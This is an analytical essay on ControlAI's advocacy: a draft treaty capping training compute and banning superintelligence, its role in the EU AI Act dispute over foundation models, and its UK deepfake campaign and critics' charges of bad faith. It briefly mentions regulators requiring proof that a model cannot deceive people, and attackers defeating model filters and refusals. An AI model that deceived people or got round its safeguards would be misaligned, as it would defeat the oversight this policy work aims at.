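The GPT-4 figure, twenty times the proposed ceiling, is a June 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, because OpenAI has not published the real one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model it released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. That works out to roughly 3 × 10²³, which is under the ceiling. Miotti and Wasil described 10²⁴ as "around the size of ChatGPT", which suggests a freeze at about the level of the time. If Epoch is right, the cap would have limited companies to less compute than OpenAI had used for a model it had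 been selling since March. The cap was also a tenth of the compute threshold that the EU later put in its AI Act, which brings extra duties but no ban.

Article II of the treaty would have required states to prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above the ceiling as well as their development, with no exception for systems that already existed. Read literally, it would have made GPT-4 illegal in every country that joined.

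The rules for the middle band may have been stricter than they look. The band spans a factor of 1,000 in compute, and a model with one billion parameters would enter it after training on about 167 billion tokens. The 20-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI released for free in 2022 would almost certainly have fallen within it. Under the treaty, developers in this band would need safeguards such as audits and risk assessments. Miotti and Wasil ask for affirmative evidence that extinction risk is acceptably low, but admit that experts do not know how to provide it. A regulator who applied that requirement literally could not have approved any model in the band, so the ban would in effect have started at the lower threshold.

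The paper appears to reverse the risks of setting the ceiling too low or too high. It warns that if the ceiling is "too low", AGI could emerge outside MAGIC, and that if it is "too high", safe development would be delayed. A low ceiling prohibits more, so it must be the other way round. The error is still in Miotti's current version.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

A cap on compute limits ability only while the compute needed to reach a given ability stays the same. If better methods cut that compute by a factor of *k* every year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap would achieve what originally took 10²⁴ × *kᵗ* FLOP. A company could legally match GPT-4 once *kᵗ* reached 20. That would take about 4.3 years if methods doubled in efficiency every year, and about 2.7 if they tripled. At the faster rate, a cap that began in November 2023 would have allowed companies to match GPT-4 by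 the middle of 2026.

To keep the limit on ability constant, governments would have to lower the ceiling as fast as training became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, the ceiling would fall to 5 × 10²³ after one year and to about 10²¹, where the danger threshold began, after ten. Training runs that ControlAI had promised to leave almost alone would then be close to a total ban. More and more people would also be able to afford a run of that size, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

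Hausenloy and colleagues saw the problem and said that MAGIC should lower the threshold over time. The treaty provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and Article III acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve. A future international agency would take over adjusting both thresholds. But the text contains no formula or voting rule. If the parties could not agree on a new number, the old one would presumably remain, and the cap would weaken as methods improved. A ceiling that fell automatically unless the parties voted to keep it would have put the burden on those who wanted to wait, which is how the same authors thought safety rules for companies should work.

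Miotti's treaty would also have states prohibit human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence outright, regardless of how much compute they used. This would cover a dangerous system built with little compute, but only if somebody recognised it as one. The treaty defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. *Taking control* notes that current systems already matched or beat people on "a variety of intellectual tasks", with GPT-4 at the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Under the treaty's definition, a government could have argued in good faith either that GPT-4 was AGI or that it was far from it.

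### Proof of safety and an emergency shutdown

Miotti and Wasil called their safety rule "gating critical experiments". Before training a system in the regulated band, a company would have to present evidence that the system would be safe, and government inspectors would check that evidence. Purely as illustrations, they suggested that the company might have to show that it understood how its model reached conclusions, that the model could not deceive people of its own accord, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.

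They modelled their proposal on nuclear regulation. The US regulator aims to keep the added cancer risk for people living near a reactor below 0.1%. (At one point they describe this as a 0.1% chance of any increase in risk, which is a different standard.) A similar rule would have been difficult to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody had comparable data on how a large AI model might fail. Until someone did, the rule would have worked much like a moratorium. They would probably have accepted that, since they thought safety had to come first.

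The shutdown system was more practical. Developers would register large training runs with the government, and a small team of officials would watch for signs of danger. The team would have a direct line to company executives and the firms that supply computing power. If it judged the risk too high, it could order a company to stop a training run or withdraw public access to a model. The government would hold a drill every few months. In one example, officials imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users carry out serious cyberattacks, and they arrange with OpenAI to take the service offline for a few minutes.

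Such a drill would at least show how long a shutdown takes and whether the people responsible respond. But a shutdown would not stop copies of a model that had been stolen or released for public download. Conjecture had made a related point in July, when it argued that banning deployment alone leaves the developer with a finished model that can leak. The switch would therefore be much more useful during training than afterwards.

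### From one country to a treaty

Under ControlAI's plan, either the US or the UK would first impose a national cap and set up a shutdown system, then draft the treaty. A second summit would consider the treaty six months after Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year. South Korea hosted a summit in May 2024, but the governments there did not consider the treaty, and no major power has signed anything like it.

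Christiano believed that a global, well-enforced pause that included chip production would reduce risk more than responsible scaling policies could. He was more doubtful about a pause in the West alone, because chips would keep accumulating and allow a faster catch-up later, while development moved to countries with laxer rules. A commenter on his post replied that researchers had found no historical precedent for a sudden leap of this kind. ControlAI argued that export controls and sanctions would bring other countries in. These measures would take time to work, however, and the US would have to give up its lead first.

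The treaty's enforcement provisions were also weak. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and refer suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the US and China each have a veto. Any party could leave with six months' notice.

Even so, the treaty is evidence against the charge that ControlAI's leaders concealed what they wanted. By November 2023 Miotti had put his name to a public text that would ban superintelligence, AGI and any model much larger than GPT-3.

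This programme differed from a permanent ban because it made an exception for MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that the aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", and Article VI of the treaty let the international agency lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. In 2023, ControlAI wanted to stop companies from building the most powerful AI while one supervised project learned how to build it. The group had to decide what to do with that project when it wrote its next plan in 2024.

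## The campaign on foundation models in the EU AI Act

ControlAI's next campaign, in November and December 2023, opposed a push by three governments to exempt foundation models from the binding rules in the EU's nearly finished AI Act. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The group could win regulation at most, much less than the global ceiling it had just proposed. *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, a later summary by ControlAI, lists among the group's achievements that it "defeated" the exemption. The final Act does cover these models, but the European Parliament had been pressing for that since before ControlAI existed.

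### A law built around intended uses

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law. *A law for foundation models*, an analysis on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that this approach suits a toaster or a toy because the maker knows what the product is for. The draft sorted AI systems by use, prohibiting a few uses and placing strict duties on others it classed as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A foundation model has no single intended purpose, so it fell outside these categories until another company built something specific with it.

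That company alone would then have carried the duties. If a small firm had adapted GPT-4 to screen job applicants, it would have been responsible for training data it had never seen and design choices OpenAI had made, and would have risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

The EU's institutions spent the next two years trying to close this gap. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace the changes through the Council, where member states negotiate under a rotating presidency. Slovenia wrote into the text that general-purpose AI was not covered as such. France, which held the presidency next, proposed some duties for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and the Czech Republic wanted those systems to meet all the high-risk duties. In June 2023 Parliament went further with Article 28b, which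 set nine duties for anyone who developed a foundation model, whatever its use. Developers would have had to identify foreseeable risks, test their models and document them. The same duties would have applied to Google and a start-up, and *A law for foundation models* warned that this would strengthen the biggest companies, which could most easily afford to comply.

The tiered approach was meant to solve that problem. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission seemed close to agreeing on it on 24 October 2023, at a closed meeting known as a trilogue. On 5 November, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, presented a draft that would require every provider of a foundation model to document the model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their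 systemic risks (risks to society at large) and undergo audits. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a Spanish proposal of 7 November to give the Commission sole power to enforce some of these duties. The Commission could demand access to a model, and would have to test "high-impact" models using red teams, people who act as attackers.

Nobody had settled which models those were. The Council wanted the Commission to define them within 18 months of the Act coming into force, but Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself.

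### From the walkout to the agreement

On Friday 10 November, Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting. France, backed by Germany and Italy, now opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven place the walkout at a Council meeting on the 9th, but the Friday date matches the account of Kai Zenner, who was there as an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss. In an interview for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner recalled thinking that day that the Act had a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance of passing. By the following Wednesday, he thought the odds were about even.

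The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. Its central proposal was "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Companies would publish data sheets about their models, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches of the code, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. A parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in comments to Euractiv (2023). Parliament rejected it, but according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), statutory rules also lacked a qualified majority in the Council.

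The Commission followed with a compromise on 19 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final Act. All developers of such models would have to document them, and developers of models that posed a systemic risk, judged at first by training compute, would have further monitoring duties. The text mentioned no sanctions.

This became the basis for the talks, but they remained stuck. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that at a meeting on 27 November, Parliament would accept a code of conduct only if it came with binding duties. For models with systemic risk, Parliament wanted rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. Spain, which represented governments that disagreed with one another, said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. The last trilogue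 opened on 6 December, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. DataEthics' *How the EU became world champion in democratic regulation of artificial intelligence* puts the length of the talks at almost 40 hours.

### The case for self-regulation

The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, compared models to the programming language C in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He pointed out that criminals can write malware in C, but the law bans the malware rather than the language. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a C programmer has to supply the harmful idea, whereas a capable model may supply much of it.

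Competition was the other main argument. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reports that Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology to compete at the top level in AI. The governments also objected to an idea from June that a code should at first bind only the biggest providers, most of them American, because customers might then trust the smaller European ones less. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, gave a less flattering explanation, which was that Germany was backing its own developer, Aleph Alpha, while Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an ally of President Macron, led Mistral's lobbying. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation of AI.

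Industry associations supported the governments in a series of letters. Table.Media reported on 17 November that the main German and French employers' federations opposed the two tiers. Six days later the heads of more than 30 digital industry bodies signed DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), which accepted transparency rules for foundation models but nothing more. They argued that nobody could measure which models were "high-impact", and said that a firm with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single AI product. On 27 November technology associations sent the negotiators another letter, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), in which they complained of unclear scopes and definitions.

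The complaint about measurement was fair, since training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The €300,000 figure supports their case less, because it is a small firm's cost of selling a product, and exempting the company that made the underlying model wouldn't lower it. Verfassungsblog (2023) published an estimate that compliance would add roughly 1% to a developer's costs for a model somewhat smaller than GPT-4, an increase that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could presumably have afforded.

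### ControlAI's arguments and what it did

ControlAI argued that an exemption would leave the most powerful and dangerous AI unregulated and would make small businesses "entirely liable" for harms caused by models they had not built.

The claim about powerful models was partly right. As Meyer pointed out, the ChatGPT app could still have fallen under the rules even if GPT-4, the model behind it, did not. But rules for apps would not affect how a company trains a model or whether it tests the model before supplying it to others. The Future of Life Institute similarly argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that an app developer can't repair poor training data or inspect a model it only rents. It also doubted that companies would keep to voluntary codes, since X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation.

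The argument about small firms had wide support. The European Digital SME Alliance had raised it on behalf of 45,000 enterprises, and Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) made it again on 5 December. But "entirely liable" was an overstatement, because the AI Act mainly imposes duties and fines, while other laws determine who compensates people harmed by a product. The duties would have moved to the smaller firm, but the Act would not have made it pay for every harm.

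Extinction, the danger ControlAI was founded to prevent, is not part of either argument. Miotti's draft treaty was already public, and a campaign group may reasonably use whatever argument suits the law under debate, though a critic could cite the omission as an example of the group blurring extinction with other matters. The negotiators in Brussels cared much more about small firms' compliance costs than about a prohibition nobody there had proposed.

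There is little evidence of what ControlAI did in the campaign. Its own summary lists no adverts, letters or meetings and names no official it persuaded. The action with clear dates is a YouGov poll in France, Germany and Italy, the three objecting countries, and Spain, which chaired the Council. YouGov questioned between 1,052 and 1,136 adults in each country from 21 to 28 November. The results reached the press on 29 November, and ControlAI published *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023) on 1 December, the day the member states' ambassadors were due to discuss Spain's new negotiating mandate.

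In all four countries, over 80% of respondents thought the Act should hold the creators of AI models wholly or partly responsible for harm, and no more than 6% wanted only distributors held responsible. More than two thirds wanted creators to prove that foundation models were safe; in Spain, 78% did. Support for registering large training runs ranged from 63% in France to 68% in Germany. In France, 19% of respondents trusted technology chief executives to act in the public's interest on AI, and 70% did not.

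These results were useful against governments that claimed to be protecting national interests, but they don't show that voters objected to the joint paper itself. The 80% includes everyone who would split the responsibility in any proportion, but *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported that the respondents wanted the creators to be liable "instead of" smaller firms and users. The demand for proof of safety was much stronger than anything the negotiators were discussing, and closer to the rule that Miotti and Wasil had proposed in October.

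Davies's article for the broadcaster Euronews is also the best evidence for ControlAI's claim that it "drove" media attention to the exemption. The article gives the poll several sentences, including an anonymous parliament official's "declaration of war" remark, which ControlAI passed on and Euractiv had published ten days earlier. But Davies began with an open letter from another organisation, and the dispute had already been in the news for almost three weeks.

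### What the Act requires now

The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would be almost exactly at the threshold. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The developer must also test the model, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model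 against theft. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, which partly answers the complaint about measurement.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission had published a code of practice that companies could use to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. The governments that had wanted a code got one, but the law also imposed binding duties.

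From 2 August 2026, the Act as adopted lets the Commission fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On that timetable, the Commission had held this power for about two months by early October 2026, too short a time to judge how strictly it will enforce the rules. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who defeated the exemption

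Parliament has the strongest claim to credit. It had written duties for foundation models into its text four months before ControlAI was founded, and its debate on general-purpose AI went back to the summer of 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Act could not pass without Parliament's consent, and on 10 November its negotiators showed they were prepared to walk away. Even Voss, whose centre-right group had been sceptical of earlier proposals to regulate ChatGPT strictly, rejected the joint paper. With elections due in June 2024, the governments also risked losing the whole law if they held out.

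Spain contributed the tiered draft, and Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* records outside backing for it. By late November, though, the Spanish presidency had retreated to codes of conduct, so only Parliament still insisted on binding rules. The Commission's compromise of 19 November already included documentation for all models and extra duties based on compute, two days before YouGov started interviewing for ControlAI.

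In the nine days between the first coverage of the poll and the deal on 8 December, ControlAI may have made it a little harder for France, Germany and Italy to hold out, but many others were also pressing them to give way. Atomium, a European science and democracy group, had written to the three countries' leaders on 26 November. Amnesty International appealed to them on the 27th, and AI experts wrote to the German government on the 28th. ControlAI has produced no evidence that its poll changed a government's position, and the deal would probably have been much the same without the poll.

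It is also debatable how thoroughly anyone defeated the exemption. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, thought industry had largely won. It reported that the negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding duties, including checks on fundamental rights, and left most models with only transparency rules. It also said that GPT-4 was then the only system above the compute threshold. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and the head of Aleph Alpha was also content. Corporate Europe Observatory probably undervalues the duties on the most powerful models, which the joint paper would have left to a voluntary code. ControlAI's side got stricter rules than the joint paper proposed but considerably weaker ones than Article 28b, and the result was close to the tiered draft that France had attacked.

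The Act does little for ControlAI's larger aim. It prohibits certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but bans no model for being too capable. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a particular model, but a company that meets its duties may keep building larger ones. The Act also generally does not cover models in research and development before they reach the market, so a company could train a very dangerous system and keep it in-house without breaching these rules.

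## The campaign to ban deepfakes

ControlAI's third campaign ran from December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, to June 2024. The group wanted governments to make deepfakes a crime and to hold companies liable when their technology is used to make them. The demand for liability extended an argument from the AI Act campaign, that developers should share responsibility for what people do with their models. Extinction hardly appeared in the campaign's public material, and critics later cited the campaign as evidence of bad faith.

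### Two definitions

*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), the campaign's policy paper, defines deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, "that a reasonable person would mistake as real". ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), a summary published on 31 January, gives the same definition and adds that it excludes satire, memes and parody. Actors could still license their likeness, because they would have consented. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the text legislators were asked to support, replaces the realism test with a list of purposes: sexual imagery, fraud and undermining democracy.

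The choice between the two definitions affects some of the most common cases. A fake nude image labelled as AI-generated would fool nobody, so it falls outside the first definition. Yet Miotti and Wasil argue in the same paper that such an image humiliates the woman in it whether or not it is labelled. The second definition covers her case, but for political material it would leave a court to decide whether somebody had meant to undermine democracy. The first definition does not by itself exclude satire, since a realistic joke about a politician can fool a reasonable person. A law based on it would need an explicit exception for satire.

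### One image through the supply chain

One of the paper's examples comes from a high school in New Jersey, where more than 30 girls learned in October 2023 that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. According to press reports that Miotti and Wasil cite, the girls didn't know which boys were responsible or whether copies still existed. In a similar case, a boy might copy a classmate's photo from social media, upload it to an app that replaces her clothes with a naked body, and post the result. The app might use an image model that another company trained and run on servers rented from a cloud provider.

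Under the proposal, long before the boy opened the app, the model's developer would have had to make the model unable to produce sexual deepfakes or make it refuse to, show that users could not easily get round the safeguards, and guarantee that the training data contained nothing illegal. The last requirement followed a December 2023 report by Stanford's Internet Observatory of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The organisation behind the dataset withdrew it, but no law had required the organisation to check for such material. The paper cites GPS chips as a precedent for building limits into a product, because manufacturers must design them to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

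Miotti and Wasil call the app maker a "model provider". It would have to verify its users' accounts, look for attempts to make deepfakes and cut off the people responsible, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. It could do this only if the model stayed on servers under its control and users sent their requests over the internet, through an API. But people download DeepFaceLab, a popular deepfake tool, so its makers can't see how people use it or take it back. Sites that host such software for others, including GitHub, also count as model providers.

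The cloud company would have a similar duty to monitor its customers. The paper's example is Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which lost computing power after researchers found child sexual material there. Miotti and Wasil name Amazon as the supplier, but the article they cite reports that OctoML, a smaller firm that ran models for Civitai, ended its partnership with the site. The supply chain can evidently have more links than the paper's diagram shows. Cutting off services can still work. MrDeepFakes, a forum that the paper describes as one of the most popular for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 and blamed the permanent loss of a critical service provider.

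The paper relies on Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 to cover the social network where the boy posts the image. The act requires platforms to manage the risk of illegal content, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Miotti and Wasil approved of it but thought it applied too late, after users had already shared an image many times.

The boy would commit one crime by making the image and another by sharing it, and his classmate could sue him. The companies would be liable only for negligence, so a developer that had taken reasonable steps would owe nothing if the boy got past its safeguards. "Ban" is therefore a loose word for what the proposal would do to companies, although they would have to show that they had taken those steps, as the group's 2023 proposals required for extinction risk. A shorter version from ControlAI is harsher and would make everyone involved accountable for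 the damage they cause.

### Whether a ban could work

An outright ban may not be technically feasible. Miotti and Wasil acknowledged that nobody can withdraw deepfake software once people have downloaded it, and Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion for download in August 2022. By the time of the campaign, anyone with a good graphics card could run an image model at home, where no app maker or cloud company could stop them. Only the law against creators would apply to these users, and Miotti and Wasil had argued that such a law is not enough.

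Consent is a further problem, because a photo given to a model doesn't show whether the woman in it has agreed. A developer could block every request to undress a real person, and nobody would lose much. Voices are harder, since a cloned voice reading out bank details might be used for fraud or in a film.

The paper's argument against watermarking also counts against its own safeguards. Watermarking hides a statistical signal in AI-generated material so that software can detect it. The paper cites researchers at Harvard who found that watermarks would "likely" not withstand a determined attacker. On its campaign page, ControlAI dropped the qualifier and said that watermarks AI can't easily remove are impossible. But a determined attacker can often defeat filters and refusals too, especially with a copy of the model on his own computer. If that is a reason to reject watermarks, it is also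 a reason to doubt that developers could show their safeguards are hard to circumvent.

A more modest defence of the proposal is that a law can be worth having if it makes abuse more difficult. The paper compares deepfakes to malware and child abuse material, and laws have not eliminated either. By 2022, some apps could produce a deepfake in under 30 seconds. Many teenagers who would use such an app on impulse would probably not install and configure a model themselves, but organised fraudsters would. So the proposal might have prevented a good deal of sexual abuse in schools but little fraud.

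The rule would also have ended the open release of most capable image models, because a developer that must be able to withdraw access can't publish its model for download. Miotti and Wasil do not discuss this drawback. They do discuss free speech, and point out that American courts already allow limits on it in copyright and defamation law. Their two leading cases, *New York Times v. Sullivan* and *Hustler v. Falwell*, protected publishers who had criticised or mocked public figures. Those cases help to define an exception for satire, but help less with whether the maker of a general tool should be liable for what a user creates.

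### The 400% and 3,000% figures

The campaign's main evidence of urgency was that between 2022 and 2023 deepfake sexual content had grown by over 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. Miotti and Wasil took the first figure from Home Security Heroes, a consumer website about security products, and the second from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks.

The first figure counts pornographic deepfake videos found online, which more than quintupled. It excludes still images and anything people shared privately, so it would miss most cases like the one in New Jersey. The second figure, for "deepfake fraud", counts only the attempts Onfido detected to pass an identity check with a deepfake. It leaves out successful frauds, the money people lost and scams that involve no identity check. ControlAI gave the percentages without the totals, so the 3,000% increase, which means 31 times as many attempts,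 could be a rise from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000.

The trend in both figures is probably real, since the tools were becoming cheaper and easier to use. But Onfido had a commercial interest in alarming its customers. So did Regula, another seller of identity checks and the source of the paper's claim that over a third of businesses had experienced deepfake fraud. Readers of the campaign's material could not tell from these numbers how much harm deepfakes were doing.

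### What the campaign produced

ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists as an achievement that a cross-party group of 64 UK legislators endorsed its policy. The claim is about right, since the campaign statement has 63 names under it. The signatories were 41 members of the House of Commons, 11 of the Lords and 11 of the parliaments and assemblies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They ranged from John McDonnell and Richard Burgon on the Labour left to Danny Kruger and Miriam Cates, who were then on the Conservative right.

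The list was substantial for a group a few months old, but it amounted to about 6% of the Commons, and more than a dozen of the MPs left parliament at the July 2024 election. The statement they endorsed was also less specific than the policy. It says that liability must cover production as well as sharing, and calls for holding producers of deepfake technology to account. It doesn't mention negligence, customer checks or cloud companies, so an MP could have signed it with only purpose-built apps in mind.

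The Scottish Parliament motion, which ControlAI dates to 29 February 2024, supported the group by name. ControlAI does not claim that the parliament passed it. Any member may lodge a motion, and many never come to a vote.

The group also drafted bills for the UK and the US. It offered the British text to any MP willing to introduce it as a private member's bill (one from a member who is not a minister), along with a shorter amendment that an MP could attach to existing legislation. The group does not claim that anyone introduced either. The campaign gave ControlAI practice in writing a law first and then looking for a sponsor, the method it would later use for superintelligence.

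ControlAI and its partner, the Future of Life Institute, give slightly conflicting accounts of the coalition. ControlAI says it "spearheaded" the global coalition, called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says the institute launched the campaign in February 2024, and lists ControlAI as a supporter alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and others. The institute's page has almost the same definition of a deepfake and the same two growth figures that ControlAI had published in January, which suggests that ControlAI contributed more than an endorsement. ControlAI may well have supplied the policy while the institute, the larger organisation, ran the public campaign.

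The coalition outlasted ControlAI's own campaign. *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024) announced in August that both had joined, and repeated the demand for liability at every stage of the supply chain. Most of the partners had no particular interest in superintelligence but had good reasons of their own to want the law changed. This made the coalition broader but less useful for anything except deepfakes.

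### What UK law has prohibited since

UK law already covered more than the campaign implied. In England and Wales, an offence of sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes that only appear to show the person, took effect on 31 January 2024. On the same day, ControlAI wrote that no laws were effectively limiting the production and dissemination of deepfakes. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended in 1994, prohibits making indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, so the boy in the school example would have broken the law in England. The Fraud Act 2006 covers investment scams, whatever technology the fraudster uses. Miotti and Wasil nevertheless said a benefit of their proposal was that it would outlaw scams like the one in January 2024 that used over 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak.

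The clearest gap was the creation of sexual deepfakes of adults. In April 2024, during the campaign, the government announced that it would make this an offence through its Criminal Justice Bill, but the bill fell when Sunak called the July election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask somebody else to create one. Ministers brought that offence into force in February 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualised images of women and children.

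Other measures targeted the tools. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, would punish anyone who makes, possesses or supplies an AI tool "made or adapted" for producing child sexual abuse images. In December 2025 ministers said they would also ban apps that digitally undress people.

The law on sexual images has moved a long way towards ControlAI's proposal for creators and some way towards its proposal for app makers. But the measures on tools target those designed for abuse, whereas ControlAI wanted the developer of any capable image model to be liable for failing to prevent abuse. Miotti and Wasil had criticised a similar limit in the Criminal Justice Bill, whose equipment offence required proof of intent. They expected app makers to claim that they only meant to help people alter images with consent. A test based on what a tool was made or adapted for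 is harder to evade in this way, but it still leaves out the general-purpose model in the school example and the cloud company that runs it. None of these measures creates a general offence of making political deepfakes.

There is little evidence that ControlAI caused any of this. The Law Commission, an official body that recommends reforms, had consulted on intimate images in 2021, and the Ministry of Justice promised new laws in November 2022, almost a year before the group existed. The government had also introduced the Criminal Justice Bill before the campaign began.

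The best argument that the campaign had some influence is its list of supporters. One, Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, introduced her own bill on sexual deepfakes in September 2024 and then pressed ministers to put the creation offence into the Data Act. Another, Jess Phillips, became the minister responsible for violence against women and girls in July 2024. ControlAI may have encouraged them or supplied arguments, but Phillips had campaigned on violence against women for years, and it is just as likely that the group recruited people who already cared about the problem. ControlAI does not list the new offences among its achievements. Its claims here are more careful than those it made about the Bletchley summit, because nearly all of them are about its own actions.

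### The dispute over motive

Oliver Habryka, who had defended the video on ControlAI's truck, was much harsher about the deepfake campaign in the comments on Alfour's *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). He said that the campaign page greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and contained no real arguments. He also guessed that the group had acted in bad faith, writing that he would be surprised if its leaders really thought deepfakes were so harmful and that he suspected they wanted to slow AI down. In his view, leaving extinction risk aside, deepfakes obviously did not justify substantial regulation of AI.

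Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and pointed out that the page does give arguments. According to the page, deepfakes make identity theft and scams easier, and people use them to make pornography of others without consent, which most of the public finds abhorrent. Anyone could be a victim, because one photo or ten seconds of recorded speech is enough. Alfour said the full arguments were on the separate report page. He asked Habryka which passages exaggerated the harm and invited him to write out the cost-benefit case he had mentioned.

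Habryka has a point about the statistics. The growth figures had no totals, companies with something to sell supplied several of the numbers, and the page made stronger claims about watermarks than the research behind it supported. But Alfour is right that the harms are real and that the group had published its reasoning. The New Jersey case alone would justify some kind of law. Deciding whether it would also justify a duty on every image developer and cloud company requires an estimate of the costs and benefits, which neither man attempted.

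Alfour's reply did not directly address the charge about motive, and a campaigner can describe a real harm accurately and still have another reason for campaigning on it. Miotti and Wasil's February 2024 paper is more informative about motive. They wrote that deepfake laws could also put in place "guardrails and processes" against later threats from AI, and referred readers to their papers on extinction risk and a global compute cap. They favoured regulating AI as a technology, not just particular uses of it, and noted that identity checks on cloud customers could help governments spot sudden dangers from AI systems.

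So Habryka was probably right that deepfakes were partly a means to a larger end. That doesn't mean the authors were insincere about deepfakes, and they had stated the connection publicly under their own names. But very few people would have read that far, and the campaign page that most people saw does not mention extinction.

### The charge of conflation

In a later LessWrong thread, Habryka also made the broader charge that ControlAI's leaders were deceptive and blurred existential risk with other issues. Alex Amadori, who works at ControlAI, replied that Habryka opened with sweeping claims and retreated to much smaller ones when challenged. Amadori said these were that the group had once campaigned against deepfakes, and that in 2023 Alfour had privately asked LessWrong's team to moderate two comments he found unreasonably mean. Amadori had not been on the call where Alfour made the request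 and did not know exactly what he had asked for. He argued that a single private request could not outweigh years of public work to get people talking about extinction.

Miotti answered with his list of public statements since 2023. It includes Leahy's appearance at a Cambridge Union debate in October 2023 and two long publications on the dangers of superintelligence in October 2024, but nothing between those months. The list is therefore evidence that the leaders spoke openly about extinction before and after the deepfake campaign, but not that they did so during the period critics complain about. Miotti also mentioned the 130 or more lawmakers who have backed campaigns that explicitly refer to extinction, but that support came after this period too.

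In ControlAI's own list of its media coverage, the headlines from October 2023 are about a one-in-four chance that AI would destroy humanity. From January to April 2024, nearly all the coverage is about deepfakes, including interviews on Talk TV and in the German newspaper FAZ. The larger danger still received some attention in a Times report from May 2024 on humanity's lack of protection against AI, and Miotti's draft treaty against superintelligence had been public since November 2023.

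ControlAI mostly kept extinction out of its campaign against deepfakes, so "conflation" is not quite the right word. To conflate the two issues, it would have had to present deepfakes as part of the danger of extinction, or use support for one policy as support for the other. There are traces of that. The October 2023 poll asked about both subjects, and a headline put the deepfake ban and smarter-than-human AI side by side. The campaign page appealed for laws "to keep humanity in control of deepfakes", which borrows language from warnings about extinction. The clearest example comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose policy specialist published an article in April 2024 headlined "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe".

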